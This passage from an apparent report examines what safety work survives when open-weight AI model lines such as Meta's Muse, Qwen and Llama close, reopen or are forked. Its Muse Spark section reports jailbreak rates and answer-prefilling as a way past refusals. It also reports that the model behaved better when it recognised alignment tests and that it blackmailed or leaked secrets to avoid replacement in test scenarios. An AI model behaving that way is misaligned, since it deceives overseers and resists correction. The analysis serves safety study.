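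A fork also needs a private way for people to report flaws and a way to tell its users about fixes. Apache Kvrocks, a Redis-compatible database that is not a fork, shows what can happen without a clear process. It included Lua code with two flaws that Redis had disclosed, at least when built with certain settings. Its maintainers acknowledged and fixed both. Yang (2026), in *Apache Kvrocks affected by CVE-2024-31449 and CVE-2025-49844 (Redis Lua)*, found that they had published no advisory, had not marked the changes as security fixes in the release notes, and had switched off private reporting on GitHub. The main public vulnerability database did not list Kvrocks under either flaw, so automatic scanners could not warn people running old versions. The Apache foundation does have a central security address, and Yang wrote to it to ask for formal advisories.

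Finally, a fork needs tests. It inherits the original's automated tests with the code, and these can show whether a patch has broken an existing feature. They are less useful for new flaws, which nobody has written tests for yet, and any tests the vendor adds later come under its new licence. Debian used a tool that detects memory errors to reproduce two of the May flaws in Valkey, which confirmed that the fork needed patching. But the patch that Debian miscopied into Redis reached a released package before anyone noticed the wrong return values.

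## Open-weight lines that closed, and some that reopened

It takes some care to say when Meta's or Alibaba's open-weight line closed, because AI developers decide model by model whether to publish weights. Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis each moved a whole product to new license terms on a single day, and those terms applied to every later version. In a single week of October 2026, however, Meta began selling access to its best model and published the weights of an older one. Alibaba withheld the weights of its largest Qwen models for most of a year while publishing those of smaller ones, then published the weights of a large one.

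| Date | Developer and model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Meta, first Llama | Published | Meta's own licence |
| September 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Kept back | Hosted use only |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | Kept back | Free to use in Meta's app and website |
| July 2026 | Moonshot, K3 | Published | Narrower licence than K2 |
| 10 August 2026 | Meta, Muse Glimmer | Published | Apache 2.0 |
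| August 2026 | Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Max | Published | Alibaba's own licence |
| 12 October 2026 | Meta, Muse Wonder | Kept back | Hosted use only |
| 15 October 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark Open | Published | Muse Model License, with commercial limits |

### From Llama to Muse

Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Llama gave Meta influence over other developers, while its rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the Llama 4 models got a middling reception from users and in independent rankings.

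Meta then started again with a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the co-founder of the data company Scale AI. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta would withhold the architecture and code of the group's first model, Muse Spark, but hoped to open later versions. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* was firmer, reporting that Meta planned to release a version under an open source licence. On the day Meta released the closed model, Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include new open source models.

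Wang later gave safety as the reason for the closed release. Telecom Live's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy* quotes him telling Bloomberg that Muse Spark "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training". He named biological risk in particular and said other laboratories were having the same problem. Meta still released the model to the public through its own products, and in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* it judged the remaining risks acceptable for that use.

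Four months later Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a laptop. Meta made it by distilling Muse Spark, which means training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, which Elasticsearch used before 2021. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, calling this "markedly different from Llama" because there were no commercial restrictions. She added that Meta had still kept back the training data and code. Even so, anyone can fork Glimmer and sell the result without asking Meta.

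On the same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favour of open models, and Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan describes as its most advanced model on the market. Meta released them as Muse Spark Open on 15 October. By then the model was no longer Meta's most advanced, because Muse Spark 1.3 had come out, followed by Muse Wonder on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes access to that model through a paid API and a coding tool, and does not mention releasing its weights.

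### The licence for Muse Spark Open

The new licence lets developers adapt the model and build it into their own software for free. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, lists the main conditions. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and nobody may use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months.

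Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, gives the threshold as $20 million a month across the company's entire business. The two accounts differ by a factor of twelve. A mid-sized hosting company could need Meta's permission under one but not the other, so it should check the licence itself.

The condition Lambert lists last may matter more to anyone considering a fork. The restrictions also cover derivatives and the model's outputs, so he thinks it is legally unclear whether people can safely train on those outputs. Suppose a group wanted to repair an old Llama derivative by training it on several thousand good refusals written by Muse Spark Open. This would be about as close as one can get to backporting a fix to a model, but the repaired Llama might then also come under the Muse licence, with its label and revenue threshold.

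In practice, people may not worry much about the licence. Lambert says almost nobody complied with similar labelling rules for Llama, and he expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. No court has tested the licence, and a hobbyist can accept that uncertainty more easily than a company whose lawyers have to approve each model.

### Why Meta closed Muse Spark and then opened it

Wang's explanation fits part of what Meta did next. Before publishing the weights, Meta trained the model further so that it would stay safe without the guardrails of Meta's own services. Lambert thinks this lowered the model's score by about one point on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. A company that cared only about rankings would have had little reason to accept a lower score.

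Other facts are harder to reconcile with it. Meta had told reporters about an open version before Wang gave his reason. The version it eventually published was also a later one, presumably more capable than the model that had caused concern. Either additional training dealt with the danger, or Meta came to think the danger was smaller than it had feared. The training would be reassuring only if it also withstands attempts to undo it. Meta wrote that the model met the thresholds in its safety framework, but it had not yet published the full evaluation report on the day it released the weights.

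Safety also can't explain the revenue threshold. Large hosting companies are probably better able than small ones to run filters and monitor for abuse, so a licence written for safety would hardly single them out. The threshold makes sense as a way to get a share of what they earn. Lambert says other developers of open models use similar clauses for that purpose.

The reason Zuckerberg stressed was competition. He argued that American open models should be the best in the world, and that Washington should remove the obstacles to this instead of restricting foreign models. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reports that he also argued in the essay that control of advanced AI by a few companies or governments would leave everyone else worse off. That argument would apply most strongly to Meta's best model, which Meta keeps closed.

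In October, Wang said more candidly that Meta does not usually open its most powerful models, for reasons of both safety and capability, but intends to keep publishing good ones, according to Yicai's Chinese business news report *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026). "Capability" is vague, but it may mean that Meta does not want to give its best work to competitors.

These motives are hard to separate by looking at which model Meta published, because a cautious company and a purely commercial one might well have chosen the same one. Chinese developers had already released models that were stronger at coding. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, Moonshot's K3 scored 85 and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, though Meta's model did better than all the rivals Meta listed on a test of using software tools. When free models of similar strength are already available, Meta loses few customers by publishing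 another, and doing so adds less danger than publishing a model with no equal would.

Regulation seems to have helped only a little. Kitson suggests that the release aligns with the European AI Act, which exempts open source models from some documentation duties. But the exemption covers only models that are truly open source and pose no systemic risk. Muse Spark Open has commercial restrictions, and a model of its size may well count as a systemic risk. Glimmer, with its Apache licence and 30 billion parameters, is a much better candidate for the exemption.

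Competition from China probably best explains why Meta returned to open weights, and revenue probably best explains the terms it chose. The safety concern may have been real but may have caused only part of the six-month delay.

### Alibaba and Moonshot

Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed, and later Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus and the 3.7 line, but it never stopped publishing the weights of smaller Qwen models. Some members of the Qwen team left during this period, which gave users another reason to worry about the line's future. In August 2026, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max under its own licence.

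Alibaba has business reasons both to keep its largest model on its own servers and to release small ones for free. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, describes how Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud platform to business customers in markets including Southeast Asia and Africa. If the largest model runs only on Alibaba's servers, customers who want it have to use Alibaba's cloud. Small free models bring in developers, whose derivatives attract more developers, and some of them will eventually need a cloud provider.

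This doesn't explain why Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. The timing suggests competition, because Moonshot had released K3 the month before and customers who wanted a very large open model no longer needed to wait for Alibaba. Safety looks like a weaker explanation here than in Meta's case. If Alibaba had kept Qwen3-Max closed because of the danger of large models, a newer and stronger model should have been harder to release.

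Moonshot partly closed its line in another way, by publishing K3's weights under a narrower licence. Ordinary users lost little, but companies that resell the model had to reach an agreement with Moonshot. HashiCorp and Redis had aimed their new licences at similar companies.

Some apparent closings may only be delays. When Lambert wrote on 17 October, the French company Mistral and the American company Reflection had announced scores for new models but had not yet released the weights. Muse Spark's situation looked similar in April, when the model was closed but there was a plan to open some version of it. Users who had to choose a model that month could not know when an open version would be released, or whether one ever would be.

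### How this differs from the software vendors' return

Elastic took about three and a half years to offer an open source licence again, and Redis took thirteen months. Meta published Glimmer four months after Muse Spark, and a version of Muse Spark two months after that. Alibaba took eleven months to go from a closed Max model to an open one.

The AI companies reopened faster than Redis did, but they released less. Redis returned to an open source licence with Redis 8, its current product, so outsiders could again work on the same code as the company's engineers. Muse Spark Open was already behind two of Meta's closed models when it came out. People who improve it are working on a model that Meta has moved on from, and they can't see what Meta changed in the newer ones.

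Users also don't know when the next model will open. HashiCorp's licence sets a date for each version to open, four years after its release. Wang stated only an intention, and Redis later broke a firmer promise it made in 2018. If Meta's sales fall or a rival stops publishing, Meta's reasons for opening models could disappear quickly.

Still, none of these three AI developers has given up open weights. They usually sell their best model and offer an older or smaller one for download. The Llama name comes closest to being abandoned entirely. Muse Spark was Meta's first model in a year, according to *Life After Llama*, and all of Meta's later releases have belonged to the Muse family. In August 2026 a page on Meta's developer site, *Muse Spark 1.3*, still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 as available, along with a set of safety tools for them. The listing is useful for people who need the files,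 but it doesn't mean anyone at Meta is repairing the models. Someone who runs Llama 3.1 can switch to a newer family but has received no fix for the model they have.

### What users did

Many users left Llama before Meta closed anything. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, then widened their lead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face up to August 2025 and found that the dominance of Google, Meta and OpenAI had already declined sharply. Meta released Muse Spark, which was closed, more than seven months after that data ends, so the release can't have caused this migration, although the migration may have helped persuade Meta to publish weights again.

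Hugging Face's August 2026 report shows how far it had gone. The download figures below come from CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), and the derivative counts come from Constellation Research. Meta's derivative count is an estimate based on Hugging Face's statement that Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as Meta.

| Developer | Downloads from Hugging Face in 2026 | Derivatives |
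|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2,045 million | 151,448 |
| Google | 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta | 227 million | about 58,000 |

Alibaba reports more than three billion downloads, including those from platforms other than Hugging Face. Rai says this total covers six months, while CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, calls it cumulative. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen models had nine times as many downloads as Meta's.

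Many users still stayed with Llama. Llama 3.1 and 3.2 averaged over 40 million downloads a month in 2025, and all of Meta's models together averaged about 30 million a month in 2026. Downloads seem to have fallen by only about a quarter, though the two figures come from different counts. The number of users who stayed may be higher, because people who already had a copy could keep using it without downloading anything.

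Older models generally stay popular. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the same report, says that no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. This ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the most popular files are tiny models that do routine jobs inside other software. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, according to the summary.

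The popularity of small models also helps explain why Alibaba's closings deterred so few people. Throughout the first seven months of 2026, while the largest Qwen models were closed, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives to Hugging Face every day. Few of these people could have fine-tuned a model with hundreds of billions of parameters anyway. Many of the derivatives may never have had a user, but Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counted only those with more than five downloads and found that Qwen's share had also grown throughout 2025.

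Neither Llama nor Qwen has a well-known organised fork comparable to OpenTofu. Individuals and small groups do a lot of work on both lines. Hugging Face reports that the share of downloads going to models from independent developers rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. But these developers mostly compress, adapt and republish models, and each looks after their own copies. The llama.cpp project has many contributors, but despite its name, it is software for running models from many developers. Its maintainers can fix a crash in the program without changing how any model answers a harmful request.

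Companies that use Llama have less reason to fund a fork than Terraform's users had, which helps explain the lack of one. A company with years of Terraform configurations needed software that could read them, and OpenTofu saved it from rewriting everything. A company that moves from Llama to Qwen has to adjust its prompts, repeat its fine-tuning and test the results, but this often takes only a few weeks. Paying for a fork would mean buying computing time and hiring people who can train models, and the result would have to compete with the new models Alibaba frequently releases for free.

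A company that moves to another line replaces the old safety training with a different developer's. Qwen may refuse requests that Llama answered and answer ones that Llama refused. Any tests the company ran on its Llama derivative are weak evidence about the new model, so it has to run them again. Those still using Llama also have one fewer company looking for faults in it.

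## What a model fork inherits and what stays behind

Anyone who maintains a model line after it closes has to start with what the original developer published, which for most models is the weights, a description and some test scores. The safety work also involved training data, attack prompts, monitoring systems and people, most of which stay with the developer.

### What a code fork gets

OpenTofu's engineers were new to Terraform's code, but they received its automated tests and a history of every change, often with a note explaining why it was made. If a feature broke, they could test older versions to find the change responsible, then undo it.

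The weights of a downloaded model don't show which training examples produced a refusal, or which attack a round of training was meant to stop. They don't include tests either. A maintainer has the result of the safety training but has to guess at the reasons for it.

A maintainer can change a model without understanding it, because further training works on any set of weights. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announces free tools for training Muse Spark Open through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The maintainer has to supply example answers for supervised fine-tuning and a grader to score the model's own attempts for reinforcement learning.

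### Ten parts of the safety work

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) lists protections added at several stages: data filtering, safety training, guardrails in Meta's products and automated monitoring of live traffic. The table shows where these and other parts of the safety work end up when Meta publishes a Muse model.

| Part | In the weights? | Published separately? | Could outsiders rebuild it? |
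|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Its effect only | No | Only by training a new model |
| Examples of good refusals | Their effect only | No | Yes, from public data or another model's answers |
| Human preference data | Its effect only | No | Yes, but people must compare thousands of answers |
| Reward models and graders | Their effect only | No | Yes, with a strong open model as grader |
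| Red-team prompts and findings | Only fixes made through training | Summaries | The methods, but not the findings |
| Evaluation suites | No | Some tests and most scores | Partly |
| Guard models | No | Older ones, made for Llama | Yes |
| Live monitoring | No | No | Only by whoever hosts the model |
| Incident response | No | No | Yes, by a host or a well-run fork |
| Staff | No | No | By hiring |

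Human preference data records which of two answers people liked better. Developers use it to train a reward model, which predicts those choices and can then score far more answers than people could read.

The release of Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta distilled from Muse Spark, shows how much of the safety work a developer keeps. According to Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a repost of Meta's description of the model, Meta first trained it on selected examples of safe behaviour, then used reinforcement learning to penalise violations of Meta's policies and reward helpful answers to legitimate requests. The release consists of the full weights, two compressed versions, a small companion model that speeds up text generation, and the part that processes images. Meta kept the examples, the reward signals and the adversarial tests it had built. It advises developers to do their own safety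 testing and to build test sets for their own uses.

Maintainers can write new refusals, or have another model write them, but these will follow the maintainers' idea of a good refusal. Meta says it turned its internal guidelines into testable principles and trained Muse Spark on the reasons behind them. Later training on examples that follow different principles could make the model less consistent, even if every example is sensible.

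Data filtering is the hardest part of the safety work to redo, because it requires training a new model. If the developer removed dangerous material before training, a fork inherits the resulting gap in knowledge.

### Why Meta rated the risk before safeguards

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, is the most detailed account of this work. It covers the first, closed version of Muse Spark, which nobody outside Meta can fork, but not Muse Spark Open.

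Meta tested Muse Spark in three forms. One was the finished model with no filters or product instructions. Another was a "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse. The third was Meta AI, the assistant people use, which adds instructions, tools and safeguards on Meta's servers.

The helpful-only version was important for the chemical and biological tests because they can't measure a model's knowledge if it refuses to answer. Meta wanted to find out what the model could help someone do if the refusals failed. Under Meta's rules, a model is high risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of several catastrophic scenarios. Meta may release such a model only after adding safeguards and checking that they reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

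Muse Spark scored well above the expert baseline on tests of practical virology and molecular biology. These skills also have many legitimate uses, so Meta and the British company Faculty wrote 44 more tasks about obstacles that would normally stop an attacker. Experts supplied a marking scheme for each task, and Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points.

| Kind of task | Muse Spark, helpful-only | Strongest open-weight model tested |
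|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and logistics | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Total at or above "possibly enabling" | 30 of 44 | 29 of 44 |

Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to an attack, and rated it high risk before safeguards. The open-weight model in the last column, which Meta did not name, did almost as well, and anyone could already download it. This weakens the argument that keeping Muse Spark closed protected the public from a new danger, at least for the abilities these tasks measure.

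The scores are rough, though. The same open-weight model graded all the answers, including its own. Experts disagreed about which mistakes would make a plan fail, so Meta left such mistakes out of the scoring, which could make the answers look more useful than they were. Meta also tested the models without tools or internet access and expects they would have done better with them.

The rating before safeguards is more useful to anyone considering a fork. Meta's lower rating applied to Muse Spark inside Meta AI, where people could reach the model only through Meta's products. Meta did not test what would happen if someone fine-tuned the model to do harm, because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". That assumption fails once a developer publishes the weights. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open, it mentioned the additional safety training and strong results, but no test of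 harmful fine-tuning.

### The safeguards that lowered the rating

Three kinds of safeguard brought the rating down to "moderate or lower". Meta AI refuses requests on dangerous topics, other systems detect and deter people who keep trying, and Meta monitors users' behaviour over longer periods for signs of a serious threat. Meta withheld the details because publishing them would weaken the protection. The deterrence systems and long-term monitoring are part of Meta's hosted service, so a fork does not inherit them.

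Refusals are harder to attribute to the weights. BioTIER is a set of 501 hazardous biology requests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Meta AI refused 98% of the harmful ones, while two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, refused 21% and 13%. On Meta's own chemical weapons test, Meta AI refused 99.4%. But Meta ran these tests on the whole system, including its filters and instructions, so the scores don't show how often the weights alone would refuse.

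For some other risks, Meta published results for the model and for Meta AI in its slower "Thinking" mode. Lower scores are better in every row.

| Behaviour | Muse Spark alone | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Started a web or Meta search for a harmful request | 18.3% | 1.1% |
| Complied with harmful hacking tasks that involved tools | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Complied with direct requests for help with hacking | 1.5% | 2.2% |
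| Gave way under a long series of jailbreak attempts | 44.6% | 52.0% |
| Refused harmless hacking questions | 11.0% | 17.6% |
| Refused harmless hacking tasks that involved tools | 4.3% | 27.2% |

The hosted safeguards nearly eliminated harmful searches, so an operator who ran this model without them would lose most of that protection. The safeguards also made Meta AI refuse many more harmless requests, so a security team might reasonably prefer the model without them.

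The full system did worse than the model alone on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. Meta traced most of the difference to the system prompt, the written instructions a product gives a model before each conversation. These instructions made Muse Spark more willing to meet specific requests and sometimes conflicted with its safety training. Meta rewrote them before launch, which cut the jailbreak success rate from 63% to 52%.

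A system prompt is readable text, so the maintainer of a fork can rewrite it without training the model. Such an edit is about as close as a model gets to an ordinary software patch.

### Who tested Muse Spark, and what outsiders could repeat

Meta did much of the testing itself, but several organisations supplied tests or ran their own.

| Test | Who supplied or ran it | Result | Can outsiders repeat it? |
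|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple-choice questions on hazardous science | Public test, run by Meta | 88% correct in biology, 86% in chemistry | Yes |
| BioTIER refusals | SecureBio's test, run by Meta | Meta AI refused 98% | Yes, on request to SecureBio |
| The 44 attack obstacles | Meta and Faculty | 30 answers at least possibly enabling | No |
| StrongREJECT v2, jailbreaks | Meta, from a public test | 44.6% of harmful requests eventually succeeded | Only the public original |
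| FORTRESS, harmful requests | Scale AI | Risk score of 20.3, against 13.0 to 29.8 for rivals | Not with the same private questions |
| Manual jailbreaks | HandshakeAI | 9 of 58 attempts succeeded | The method, but not the prompts |
| Alignment scenarios | Apollo Research | Highest awareness of being tested that Apollo had seen | No |

Even when a test's name is public, outsiders may not get comparable scores. For StrongREJECT v2, Meta kept 161 harmful requests from the original test and added 41. It then applied increasingly strong attacks to each, the last of which used another model that adapted its approach over several turns. The original grader wrongly counted up to 30% of high-scoring answers as harmful, so Meta added a second grader to check them. Running only the public requests would therefore measure something quite different.

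Meta's own scores on this test also changed. In April, Meta published a jailbreak rate of 44.6% for the first Muse Spark. In July, its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gave the same model a rate of 25.2%. Presumably Meta had changed the attacks, the grading or the settings. A maintainer who compared a fork's score with either figure without checking how the test was run could mistake a change in the test for a change in safety.

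The manual red-teaming shows why people matter as well as tests. HandshakeAI's testers spent about 149 hours trying to break Muse Spark and Meta AI. After Meta had worked on the faults they reported, the testers retried 34 kinds of attack that had worked on earlier versions, rewriting the prompts as they went, and only two attempts succeeded. Meta described the faults in general terms, so a maintainer can learn what sort of attack to try but doesn't get prompts to run against a fork.

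Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found a different problem. Muse Spark often wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was an alignment test, and sometimes named Apollo. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Meta then searched the model's reasoning across its own tests and found such suspicions in roughly 18 to 20% of answers on public tests, but only 1 to 2% on unpublished ones. (It gives slightly different figures in two places.)

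On a public test of whether a model declines questions it can't answer, Muse Spark correctly declined 86% of the time when it had mentioned that it might be being tested, and 56% of the time otherwise. Meta cautions that other differences between the questions might explain this. If awareness of being tested is part of the cause, public tests may mislead a fork's maintainer, because they are the ones the model is most likely to recognise.

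People who have the weights do get some advantages. HandshakeAI's testers couldn't see Muse Spark's reasoning, and they weren't allowed to write the beginning of its answer, a common way to get past a refusal. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do both. They can also repeat an attack thousands of times without the developer closing their account.

### A fix needs further training and new tests

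Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, about three months after the first version. It did much better on several safety tests. In one, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company and can blackmail people or leak secrets to avoid being replaced. The share of these scenarios in which it took a harmful action fell from 47.7% with the first version to 1.1% with the new one. The success rate of attacks that hide instructions in documents or emails fell from 11.9% to 0.7%. Version 1.1 also refused fewer harmless questions about hacking.

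If Meta had published the weights of the first version and then closed the line, outsiders would have had no patch to copy. They would have had to make these improvements through their own training and then test much more than the behaviour they wanted to fix.

Version 1.1 shows why the testing has to be so broad. The model had become much better at hacking, solving 92.9% of the challenges in a standard security test, up from 65.4%. Without safeguards, the first version had been below the high-risk level for cybersecurity, but Meta could no longer rule out that rating for version 1.1. Meta repeated the chemical and biological tests, checked that the existing refusals still worked, and added safeguards for the developers who could now build on the model. A group that trains a fork to write better code could raise the same risk without noticing.

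Meta sometimes runs new tests even when it only changes how people use a model. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a smaller set of tests chosen for a mode that lets Muse Spark reason for longer and coordinate several agents. A fork's maintainers could sensibly run a full round of tests after retraining and a shorter one after adding tools. They would still lack the 44 weapons tasks, and probably no volunteer project should have them, since the material was so sensitive that Meta ran them on an isolated set of computers.

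### Model lines that publish their safety data

A few developers publish what others need to repeat their safety training. The best-known is Ai2, a non-profit research institute. For Tülu 3, released in November 2024, Ai2 started with the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, and did all the later training itself. It published the training examples, preference data, code and tests.

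About 110,000 of the roughly 940,000 examples in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data concern safety. Most come from two collections of about 50,000 each. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar, so that the model also learns when not to refuse. WildGuardMix includes the data used to train a guard model that Ai2 also released. A smaller collection, CoCoNot, covers other requests a model shouldn't simply go along with, such as questions based on a false assumption.

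Tülu 3 is good evidence that outsiders can rebuild safety training for someone else's model. Ai2 didn't need Meta's training examples, and anyone with the base version of Llama 3.1 can use Ai2's. The resulting model follows Ai2's idea of what to refuse rather than Meta's.

The computing is fairly cheap. Ai2 reported that fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model took 32 graphics processors about six hours, and the 70-billion-parameter model took 64 processors about 50 hours. At two to three dollars per processor-hour, that is roughly $400 to $600 for the small model and $6,400 to $9,600 for the large one. These figures cover all the fine-tuning examples, not just the safety ones. They exclude later training stages, failed experiments and the salaries of the people who built the data, which probably cost far more.

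Ai2's model line, Olmo, goes further because Ai2 also publishes the data from the first stage of training. Outsiders still use this data. *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026), a benchmark for methods that try to tell whether a model has seen a particular text, relies on OLMo 2's records of what went into each stage. Someone worried about a dangerous document could search the same data to see whether the model was trained on it.

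The only certain way to remove the document's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it. OLMo 2's largest version has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 6 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. By the usual rule of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, repeating that training would take around 800,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, or about $2 million. Small models cost much less. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes training one with about two billion parameters for under $5,090. So even with complete data, only a well-funded group could retrain a large model on newly filtered data, though many could afford to redo its refusal training.

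Ai2 also keeps its tests fairly consistent. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports results on the same safety tests as OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, adds four more, and gives the settings used. Olmo 3's reasoning models quickly produced degenerate text at the low randomness setting Ai2 had used for OLMo 2. An outsider who copied the older settings might have mistaken the degenerate text for damage from fine-tuning.

Ai2 has reused the Tülu 3 recipe on OLMo 2, which shows that it works on more than one base model. It is harder to find an independent group that has repeated only the safety training, checked that the refusals came back and published the cost. Such a trial would be very useful to anyone planning a fork, and a university laboratory could afford one at these prices.

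Several other model lines publish their training data and code. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released one of the largest, Apertus, in September 2025. It has up to 70 billion parameters. *Puro-2B* also lists Instella and SmolLM3, each with about 3 billion parameters. Some developers also publish training logs and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A fork's maintainer can test these checkpoints to see when a fault appeared.

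Developers can be open about the first stage of a model line's training and still leave out its safety data, so a maintainer should check specifically for the refusal examples. These examples also become outdated, so anyone who retrains a model today on Tülu 3's attack prompts, which Ai2 collected in 2024 or earlier, needs to add the jailbreaks people have invented since.

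## Withdrawn and abandoned models that others carried on

Ai2 rebuilt the safety training for Llama 3.1 as part of a research project and published every step. Most people who carry on a model have other priorities. Some let its safety work lapse, some change its refusal policy on purpose, and some build new safety training. The five cases below made the news or came from developers that write detailed reports, so they aren't a guide to how common each outcome is. Forks that nobody writes about may well get less safety work.

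### WizardLM-2

A Microsoft research group in Beijing published the language model WizardLM-2 in mid-April 2024 and removed it within hours. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) explains that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication. The board tests models for harmful behavior, such as producing violent or disturbing content. According to Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*, the team said it had "accidentally missed" this step and promised to run the tests and release the model again. Around the end of 2024, the WizardLM Team page on Hugging Face still listed only ten older models.

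By then, several people who had downloaded WizardLM-2 before its deletion had uploaded their own copies, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. One of them, alpindale, reproduced Microsoft's description of the model in *WizardLM 2 8x22B* and gave scores for general ability, but no safety results.

The hosting company OctoAI then arranged its own toxicity test. Its partner Vijil, which sells such tests, gave 9,900 provocative prompts to WizardLM-2, to the Mistral model that Microsoft had fine-tuned to make it, and to a smaller Mistral model already trained as an assistant. Another model graded the answers. The table shows the percentage that passed in some of the categories. The second-last row shows the totals OctoAI published, and the last row shows the average of all its category scores, weighted by the number of prompts.

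| Category | Prompts | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Base Mixtral 8x22B | WizardLM-2 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1,000 | 95.4 | 75.6 | 96.5 |
| Threats | 1,000 | 100 | 96.6 | 100 |
| Profanity | 1,000 | 96.4 | 79.6 | 96.4 |
| Adversarial attacks | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96.0 |
| Published total | 9,900 | 92.93 | 89.46 | 98.33 |
| Weighted average | 9,900 | 98.6 | 90.4 | 98.9 |

The published total for the smaller assistant is lower than its score in any category, so it can't be an average. On the weighted average, WizardLM-2 was much less toxic than its base model and about as toxic as an ordinary assistant. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so it had an interest in a good result. The test measured offensive language, which is weak evidence of whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

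Nobody outside Microsoft knows what the company's own test would have found, so the people who kept copies had no known fault to fix. In 2026, alpindale's copy still had 9,808 downloads in a month. Running the model has become harder, though. OpenRouter connects users to hosting companies, and its page *WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows that no company has offered the model there since 18 November 2026. The model's 141 billion parameters need about 280 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, far more than an ordinary computer has. The loss of hosting may therefore reduce its use more than Microsoft's deletion did.

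### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway created the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022, using computing power paid for by another company, Stability AI. Developers had trained the Stable Diffusion series partly on LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to five billion captioned images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included many hundreds of instances of child sexual abuse material.

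Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people had downloaded it more than six million times in the previous month. The article's writers had been asking Hugging Face and Runway why the model was still available, and they thought their questions had probably led to the removal. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stability AI said it had never released or maintained version 1.5.

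Comfy Org, which develops a popular interface for image models, posted an archive copy for testing older software, along with a lower-precision version. Comfy Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes the main file as "hash-identical" to Runway's, meaning that their digital fingerprints match. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, kept the original and hundreds of derivatives. Its spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that Civitai didn't know what data Runway had used and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

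Stable Diffusion's original release included a filter for sexual images, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) judge in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that it was no real barrier because anyone who downloaded the model could switch it off. Hugging Face recommended Safe Stable Diffusion, a version that suppresses inappropriate images. This safety work helped only people who chose that version, and the original was still the most popular image generator on the site.

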